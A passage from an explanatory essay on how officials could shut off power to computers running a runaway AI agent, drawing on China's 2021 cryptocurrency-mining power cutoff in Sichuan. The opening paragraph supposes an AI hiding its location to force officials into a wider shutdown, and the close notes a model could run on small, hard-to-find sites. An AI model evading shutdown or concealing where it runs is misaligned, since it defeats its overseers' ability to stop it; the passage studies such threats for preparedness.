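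This is a better starting point than asking who should hold the kill switch. In the example of the 28 racks, it leads to the landlord's breakers instead of the utility's. But it requires information that officials may not have in the first hour. If they don't know which racks the agent is using, they have to choose between waiting and turning off a building full of other people's computers. An AI can force that choice on them by hiding its location. Matching therefore requires preparation, with records of who runs what and where, and a phone number that someone answers at night.

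### China's order to stop supplying cryptocurrency mines

In 2021 China quickly cut off power to large numbers of computers in cryptocurrency mines, which are warehouses of machines that earn bitcoin by solving numerical puzzles. In May, a national government committee called for a crackdown on mining. On June 18, officials in Sichuan, a province with plentiful hydropower, told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects by June 20.

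The bitcoin network's total computing power worldwide, which anyone can estimate from how fast the network solves its puzzles, fell by about half between mid-May and early July. The order therefore turned off a great many machines without requiring new technology or any equipment to be installed inside the mines.

But the mines were much easier to turn off than a data center. Miners who lost power lost income but no customer data, so mines rarely had backup generators or large batteries, and the machines stopped when the supply did. In this respect, they were more like Microsoft's GPU halls near Atlanta than the invented campus. The power companies were largely state-owned and had little reason to resist the order. The miners had no realistic way to challenge it in court, and most Chinese AI data centers would presumably be in the same position today. An American utility would want to see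 the legal basis for an order before cutting the power.

The two-day deadline was also acceptable because a bitcoin mine is no more dangerous on its last day than on any other. If a utility gave the invented campus two days' notice and then cut the feeds, the campus would still run for another two days on diesel.

The shutdown also didn't last everywhere. Many owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of world mining at 44 percent in May 2021, zero in July and 22 percent in September. The recovery looks too fast to be real, and the center suspected that some miners had kept running and temporarily disguised their location. Even a government that controlled the power companies had trouble finding small sites spread across a large country, and a trained AI model can also run on a small site.
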